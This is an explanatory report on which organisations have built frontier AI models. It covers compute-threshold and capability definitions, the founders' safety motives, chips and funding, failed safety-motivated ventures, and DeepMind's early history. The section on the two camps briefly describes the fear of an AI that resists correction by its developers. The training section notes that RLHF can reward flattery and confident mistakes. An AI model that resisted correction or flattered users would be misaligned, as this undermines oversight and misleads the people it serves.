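# Who Has Built Frontier AI, and How Safety-Motivated Developers Have Fared

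## What is a frontier AI system, and what makes its developer safety-motivated?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older AI programs each did one job. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Few organisations have done it, and several of them were started by people who thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and gave that fear as a reason for building it themselves. People use "frontier" and "safety-motivated" loosely, so both terms need defining before we can ask whether that fear made any difference.

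### How developers make a large model

A large model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each carry a number called a weight. The weights are learned rather than written by hand. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over text from across the internet and has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every point. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

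Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on the number of weights (parameters) and the number of training tokens, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times their product. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

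Compute matters because of scaling laws. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, and that lower error tends to bring greater capability. A company can therefore roughly forecast that a larger training run will produce a better model, and can see that staying competitive will take a great deal of money.

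Developers then train the base model further. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which means more training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually goes like this:

1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model to score answers so that its scores match those preferences. If it gives answers A and B the scores a and b, the usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−a)).
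3. The developer adjusts the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

RLHF rewards what people approve of, which sometimes includes flattery and confident mistakes. It also blurs the distinction between alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and capabilities research, which makes them able to do more. RLHF developed largely as alignment research, much of it by safety-minded staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, but it also turned base models into products people would pay for.

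A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces human judges with automatic checks, rewarding answers such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Developers use it to train reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power during inference, when the finished model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to this later training and to inference computing. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster in the same few months that developers turned to both, though the changes came so close together that it is hard to attribute the speedup to any one of them.

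### Counting operations

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier" has no agreed definition and that some people regard the word as hype. Legislators have mostly defined it by training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Californian law calls anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, a "frontier developer", and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

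Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, the standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in ten weeks would therefore take about 5,300 of them. Real runs are less efficient. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, that would come to about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, which is consistent with the chips running at about a third of full speed.

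Regulators like compute thresholds for practical reasons. A company knows how much compute it will use before training starts, the firm renting out the chips can verify the amount, and small developers fall below the threshold without having to prove anything. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on those grounds, but only as a first filter. They say officials should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide what safeguards those models need.

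A fixed compute line stops marking the frontier as developers train larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the European line of 10^25 FLOP. It exceeded the line by only a factor of two, so the line was then close to the frontier. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the European line and 22 times GPT-4's compute. A firm that repeated the GPT-4 run that month would still have crossed the line, with less than a twentieth of the leader's compute. By the middle of 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25. Many of its figures are rough, and those it infers from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but errors of that size would not change the conclusion.

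California's higher threshold will single out the largest models for only a little longer than Europe's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run about seventeen months later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above California's 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower European threshold by the end of 2028.

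A threshold that rises with the largest training run would fix this. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI's database similarly calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. But a company planning a run could not be sure whether a moving threshold would cover its model, because that would depend on what its rivals had finished by then. Both laws instead use fixed thresholds that can be revised. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial figure for capturing the most advanced models, and the Act obliges the Commission to change it when necessary. In California a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

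A deeper problem, which revising the number would not fix, is that training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that training after the pretraining stage could be ignored because it usually used only around 1% as much compute, but the growth of reinforcement learning means this no longer holds. Training thresholds also leave out inference, the compute used when a model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that attaches any duty to inference. It gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a strong one. The critic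 Sara Hooker has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). That seems right about thresholds used alone, but the criticism is weaker when a threshold only triggers a closer look.

### Comparing with the best

Frontier AI can also be defined by what a model can do, regardless of the inputs used to build it. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies signed safety commitments that defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models". Read strictly, that definition covers only one model at a time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and nine models held the record on it in turn between March 2025 and March 2026, all of them from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. By that measure, Anthropic would not qualify, although it is generally considered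 a frontier developer. Neither would xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, even though it had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Workable definitions therefore include systems somewhat behind the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts general-purpose systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

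Brundage and colleagues acknowledge faults in their test. The cut-off is in effect the best score from a year ago, so only near-record systems pass if progress stalls, while almost every system passes if progress is fast. A model trained on, say, biological data could be dangerous and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Nobody can score a model before it exists, which makes the test awkward for a law that must apply during training. Benchmarks also tend to overstate how useful a model is in practice, and outsiders cannot score models that companies use internally and do not release.

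This report defines a frontier AI system as a general-purpose model at or near either the highest capability or the largest training compute of its time. Meeting either test is enough, because each catches cases that the other misses. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but would fall far short now. A frontier developer is an organisation that has itself trained at least one such model, which excludes the many firms that only build products on other developers' models.

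Frontier AI is different from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The frontier is relative, so there will be one as long as anybody trains models. AGI is a fixed level of capability, though people disagree about how to recognise it. The prospect of reaching AGI alarmed the people discussed next.

### Two camps

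The fear is that an AI system could outperform people in most fields while pursuing goals slightly different from the ones its developers intended. Such a system may resist correction, and do so effectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "loss of control" and judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in the relevant areas. Many who worry about AI worry as much that people will deliberately use it to cause harm, for instance by making biological weapons.

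For years, the argument was made mostly within two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the rationalists as an internet community devoted to thinking logically and removing cognitive bias. Their central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned its focus to the dangers of AI in 2005, and a year later started the blog that led to the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism is a broadly utilitarian movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some effective altruists concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both. Roughly, the rationalists supplied the arguments, while effective altruism supplied much of the funding and steered many young researchers into the field. Many people outside both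 groups share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restraints. An account called Beff Jezos announced their best-known label, effective accelerationism or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, and *Forbes* later identified the author as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a dig at effective altruism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both adopted it. Most supporters think the risk of extinction is tiny and the benefits of AI enormous. Some are more afraid that governments and a few large companies will use safety rules to keep the technology to themselves, and a small fringe would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Not all of them oppose alignment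 research. Bayeslord, another of e/acc's pseudonymous founders, called "reliability engineering" valuable but objected to being guided by fear. Many people in the technology industry hold similar opinions but have never used the label.

The industry also has critics outside both camps. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often attacks the large technology companies, called the e/acc crowd "absolutely bonkers".

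### Four meanings of "safety-motivated"

Neither camp corresponds exactly to a set of companies. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Senior executives of Google and Microsoft also signed it, though neither company was founded out of concern about that risk. Calling a developer "safety-motivated" can mean any of four things, each with its own kind of evidence.

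Launch announcements, charters and early letters record the founders' stated purpose for the organisation. The founders may have been sincere, or they may have known that the words would attract donors and idealistic engineers.

**The staff's beliefs** show up in open letters, interviews and resignations, and they change as a company hires. A firm of fifty researchers worried about safety can grow to several thousand people, most of whom came for the work or the pay.

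A developer's **legal structure** can include a nonprofit parent that controls the company, or a duty for directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Such arrangements may outlast a change in the developer's priorities, but they often permit caution without requiring it.

**Actual conduct** includes what the organisation spent, published, delayed and released, and whether it kept its promises. It matters most and is the hardest to see. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details are legitimately confidential, and that companies "checking their own homework" has a discouraging record in other industries. SB 53 helps somewhat by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

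This report calls an organisation safety-motivated if its founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for its existence, whatever it did afterwards. Staff beliefs, legal structure and conduct do not affect the label, but they can be checked against that stated reason. Classifying by conduct would make the inquiry circular, since safety-motivated developers would behave well by definition. Founders' statements can also be dated and attributed, unlike beliefs. The label is therefore not praise, and an organisation that holds it can behave worse than a rival that never claimed to be worried about AI's dangers.

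## Which organisations have built frontier AI systems?

About a dozen companies have trained a frontier model since 2018, when OpenAI and Google released the first modern large language models. Few of the companies' founders gave the dangers of AI as a reason for building it, but those few started most of the laboratories that have held the lead.

The table below lists each developer's first frontier model, counting a model as frontier if it was within about a year of the best at the time. Some entries are arguable. GPT-1 and BERT, the two models from 2018, had to be fine-tuned separately for each task, so they were only loosely general-purpose. Amazon had sold its own models for years before it released the one listed.

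Current standing is harder to determine. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different months cannot be compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and 50 on the version the firm introduced two months later. The table therefore shows how far each model trails the leader on the same version. The top three places come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

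The table also gives a lag in days for two developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Organisation | Founding year | First frontier model | Standing in late 2026 | Founders' stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-1 (2018) | Second, November | Make AGI safe and share its benefits widely |
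| Google DeepMind | Google 1998, DeepMind 2010 | Google: BERT (2018); DeepMind: Gopher (2021) | Third, November | Google: organise information; DeepMind: "solve intelligence", with safety a concern |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude (2023) | First, November | Study and build frontier AI safely |
| Meta | 2004 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 5 points behind, September | Avoid depending on rivals' platforms |
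| xAI (now in SpaceX) | 2023 | Grok-2 (2024) | 6 points behind, July | Understand the universe; Musk also cited safety |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral Large (2024) | Well behind on most tests, December | An open, European alternative |
| Amazon | 1994 | Ergo (2026) | 177 days behind, December | Commercial |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 26 points behind, October | Reach AGI; original Chinese research |
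| Alibaba | 1999 | Qwen3 (2025) | 13 points behind, September | Commercial, later AGI |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi K2 (2025) | 93 days behind, December | Reach AGI |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | GLM-4 (2024) | 26 points behind, October | Machines that think like people |

### How far behind the leaders the others are

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first depends on the evaluation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Results for the companies' previous models were also mixed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, with Claude ahead on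 programming.

The ranking below Anthropic and OpenAI changes quickly. In early June 2026, they were the only companies with a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis counted six such companies, having added SpaceXAI, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google was not among the six, but by November its Gemini 4 Carbon scored two points below OpenAI's best model.

Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the short end of the estimates for open-weight models. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it grew only because a month went by. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index since January 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months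 on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader. Days later, Artificial Analysis moved most of the index onto private tests or held-out answers, and the gap grew to twelve points. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Either developers tune open models to the public tests, or the new tests happen to cover what those models do worst, or both. Either way, three months looks like a low estimate of the lag, and Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

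### What the other founders wanted

Meta was a social-media company that wanted to depend less on other companies' platforms when it began building large models. In an essay published with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones. He argued that giving away a strong model would stop a closed rival from gaining the same control over AI. Meta took a few attempts to build a strong model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored Llama 2 at 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that Meta closed that gap only with Llama 3.1. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed the idea of AI taking over. In 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta was pursuing "superintelligence" and said it would have to be careful about which models it gave away.

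Three French researchers, one from DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They offered open models and a European alternative to American suppliers. The chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Mistral trained two models above the EU's 10^25 threshold in 2024 but has since fallen behind. In tests by Amazon (2026), Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1 on a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 3.1 on scientific tasks, compared with 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon sells a competing model, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, though it would be hard to produce a gap as wide as the one in science by choosing settings.

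Amazon built Ergo for commercial reasons. It released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as a fast, cheap open-weight model, saying that customers wanted to run AI on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the aim as building in-house models good enough for Amazon and its customers, rather than outdoing OpenAI or Anthropic. Ergo scored 65.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training.

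The Chinese founders mostly talk about AGI as a scientific goal. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He told Chinese interviewers that curiosity drove the work and that Chinese companies should stop living off other people's inventions. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, shows how little compute a near-frontier model could need. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 37 billion, on each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-times rule puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. SemiAnalysis nonetheless scored it at 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model.

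Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher trained in the United States, founded Moonshot in 2023, also with the goal of building AGI. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and described its aim as teaching machines to think like people. It signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, five years after its founding, so the signature is not evidence of why it was founded. Alibaba built its Qwen models to serve its shopping and cloud businesses, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main objective.

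Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, offers one explanation for why Moonshot gave away a model that was so expensive to train. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot could compete abroad without owning enough chips to serve everyone.

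### Is xAI safety-motivated?

Elon Musk had warned about AI for a decade and had given OpenAI much of its early money when he registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. The pause letter, which he signed, appeared thirteen days later, on 22 March.

Musk did offer a safety argument for the new company. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that April that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He said this might be the best path to safety, because a system that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy people, who are an interesting part of it. The argument is weak, because a system can find something interesting and still treat it badly, as people do with laboratory animals. But making a weak argument does not disqualify Musk as a safety-motivated founder.

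Safety was one of several reasons Musk founded xAI. When the company announced its launch in July, it said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk complained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct at least as often as he raised safety concerns, and he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form meant to serve a public purpose as well as shareholders, but CNBC later reported from state records that it had dropped that status by May 2024.

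xAI qualifies as safety-motivated if judged by Musk's interviews, but not if judged by the company's own mission statement. A reader who applies the "main reason" test strictly would probably leave it out. Musk's signature on the pause letter is poor evidence either way about why he founded xAI, since a person can think a technology is dangerous and still want to own the company that leads in it.

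In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

### How many of the leaders qualify

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the three companies that have led in capability since 2018. In the early years, the lead passed between OpenAI's GPT models and those of Google and DeepMind, which were then separate laboratories under one owner. Artificial Analysis reports that one or two laboratories at a time have topped its index for most of the time since late 2022. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June 2026.

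OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify as safety-motivated at their founding. Google is harder to classify. Its founders wanted to build a search engine, and its own researchers made BERT in 2018 and PaLM, the largest language model of 2022. DeepMind's founders, however, talked about the dangers of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, under DeepMind's chief executive. The merged laboratory therefore has mixed origins, and the next table counts it as safety-motivated because of DeepMind's. Counting it by Google's origins instead would lower the last two columns by one in every row except July 2026, when Google had no model above 50.

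| Where the line falls | Developers | Safety-motivated | With xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has led on capability since 2018 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has led on capability or training compute | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Appears in the census above | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Trained a model above 10^25 operations by mid-2025 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Meets either of the last two tests | 16 | 3 | 4 |

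If the frontier is measured by training compute, xAI also qualifies, because Grok-3 and Grok 4 were the largest known training runs of their time. So do Microsoft and Nvidia, whose joint Megatron-Turing model of October 2021 had 530 billion parameters and used nearly three times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model until then. By public estimates, Anthropic has never held the record for training compute.

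The row for 10^25 operations comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which stops in mid-2025. Twelve organisations trained these models, including some that rarely come up in arguments about AI: the oil company Aramco, the telecoms maker Huawei, Nvidia, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Inflection, a start-up co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Amazon.

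Safety-motivated developers make up a larger share of the models than of the companies. OpenAI trained eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five, for a total of 19, or 58%. Three of those 19 generate video and hardly count as general-purpose. Without them, the share is 16 of 30, or 53%.

Founders who feared AI thus make up a large majority of those who reached the very front and about a quarter of those who came near it. Both figures are correct, and people in this dispute tend to quote whichever supports their side. The claim that safety-motivated people "built AI" holds only under the narrow definition, and even then it applies only to the organisations that assembled the models.

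### The architecture, the chips and the money

Every developer in the census builds on the transformer, a type of neural network that eight researchers at Google introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. They were working on machine translation, where the best existing systems read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, so they could easily lose early words. This was also slow, because a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once had to finish each word before starting the next.

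A transformer processes all the words together. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then does the following:

1. It compares a token's query with every token's key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high total means that the other token is relevant.
2. It divides each total by the square root of the length of the lists, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well.
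3. It converts the totals into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values.

In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The result replaces the token's old representation with one that draws on the rest of the sentence, so a pronoun can take most of its meaning from the noun it stands for. In language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, since otherwise the network could have access to the word it has to predict.

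The larger of the 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips and beat the previous best English–German system by more than two points on the standard scale for translation quality. Its training took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly a million times as many. OpenAI adopted the design for GPT-1 within a year. Google's researchers wanted faster and better translation, and gave no sign of considering whether their work might cause or prevent a catastrophe.

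The chips have a similar history. Nvidia made graphics processors for video games, and in 2007 it released software that let scientists use them for other calculations. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained a record-breaking image recogniser on two Nvidia gaming cards, and most of the field followed. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing power that the other large American cloud and internet companies had acquired.

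Ownership of those chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to close a gap of millions of chips.

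Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had available to use, rather than how much they owned, in December 2025. It measures this in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. On the central estimates, the three laboratories with safety-motivated origins (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) used about 74% of the five companies' total. They used about 28% of the AI computing power running worldwide, which Epoch AI puts at around 16 million H100s.

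OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computers they use, OpenAI mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its computers before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX has since begun renting some of them to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

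Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Amazon promised Anthropic $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025. Donors worried about AI had paid for some of the early work but could not have funded the later work. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

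The cost also shuts out newcomers, though less completely than some expected. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the price of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $35–45 billion in 2026. It concluded that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had frontier computing power and were pursuing AGI, and it identified no other contenders for 2026. Thirteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world. The forecast about computing power has held up reasonably well, but Moonshot got close to the frontier with far less money. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

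These inputs were open to anyone with enough money, so they cannot by themselves explain why OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Google had the transformer, its own chips and a very profitable business, but OpenAI still reached the public first with ChatGPT. The founders' reliance on these inputs does limit how much credit or blame they can take, because a safety-motivated founder in 2021 had to rent chips and use an architecture that others had developed, with money from companies that expected a return.

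### The attempts that fell short

The census includes only developers that succeeded. At least three other groups set out to build advanced AI because they feared it, but none has released a frontier model.

The oldest is Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and intended to build AGI itself. Yudkowsky planned a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so a small team would only need to get it started. At first he wanted this to happen as soon as possible. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that the program would also need the right goals from the start, and over the next few years he came to think that this was by far the harder part.

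MIRI then spent more than a decade on the mathematics that it thought a safe design would require, and largely ignored neural networks, which were soon to become the dominant approach to AI. In 2017 it began a mostly secret research programme that involved more programming, but at the end of 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

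Connor Leahy and other members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built open imitations of GPT-3, founded Conjecture in London in 2022. They expected AGI soon and started the company to fund alignment research by selling products. Investors put in roughly $10 million, far less than the leading laboratories were raising. In 2023 Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building systems from limited parts that reason in steps a person can follow, rather than from one large opaque model. No part would be more powerful than its job required. Nobody has shown that such a system can compete with an ordinary large model. Leahy has since become better known for campaigning against the race to superintelligence.

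Safe Superintelligence had far more money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that a safe superintelligence would be their first and only product, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. The company raised $1 billion that September. In spring 2025, when it had no product and a few dozen staff, it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

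That summer Meta tried to buy the company and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross. Sutskever became chief executive. In a November 2025 interview he sounded less sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first, because people might need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. Safe Superintelligence does not appear in the 2026 rankings from Artificial Analysis or in Epoch AI's estimates of the largest users of chips. Its $3 billion would have paid for less than a tenth of the 2026 training system priced in the LessWrong post. One commenter there repeated a rumour that the company was working on models that keep learning while in use. The commenter argued that even a breakthrough would probably leak, or that rivals with more computers would rediscover it, before the company could build its own system. The company may still have made progress that outsiders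 cannot see.

Leaving out these three would distort any judgement about safety-motivated developers. Counting them, three of six attempts reached the frontier, or four of seven if xAI is included. Six cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that people who fear AI and try to build it don't always end up leading the field.

Selection also affects what the survivors look like. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took large sums from technology companies or sold themselves to one. MIRI never did, and Safe Superintelligence promised to stay out of the product market. If only organisations that accept commercial partners can afford a frontier model, then every safety-motivated developer in the census will have commercial partners, even if most safety-motivated people would prefer otherwise. Anyone who concludes from the census alone that safety talk always gives way to business,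 or that careful people can win, overlooks the groups that stayed small and the people who thought AGI too dangerous to build and so never founded anything.

Ordinary commercial developers have failed too. Inflection, for example, trained two models at around 10^25 operations, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Nobody has a full list of the companies that tried to reach the frontier and gave up, so we can't tell whether fearing AI made a founder more or less likely to get there.

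## What became of DeepMind's founding concern with safety?

DeepMind is the oldest of the three leading laboratories with safety-motivated origins, and the only one whose founders sold it outright. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained promises meant to keep a very powerful AI system out of ordinary corporate control. They spent years trying to make those promises legally binding but failed. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind from the start, gave up the title of chief executive.

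### The founders and their first investors

Of the three founders, Shane Legg had written the most about the dangers of AI. He took a doctorate in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and together they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also put this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and simpler ones count for more. The score doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so an agent with a very high score could be as good at harming people as at helping them. Legg ended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by warning that such a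 machine would have almost absolute power and that people should prepare for it.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg still worried about AI after starting the company. In 2011 he told LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a remark Émile Torres quotes in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In the same interview he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of its arrival at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

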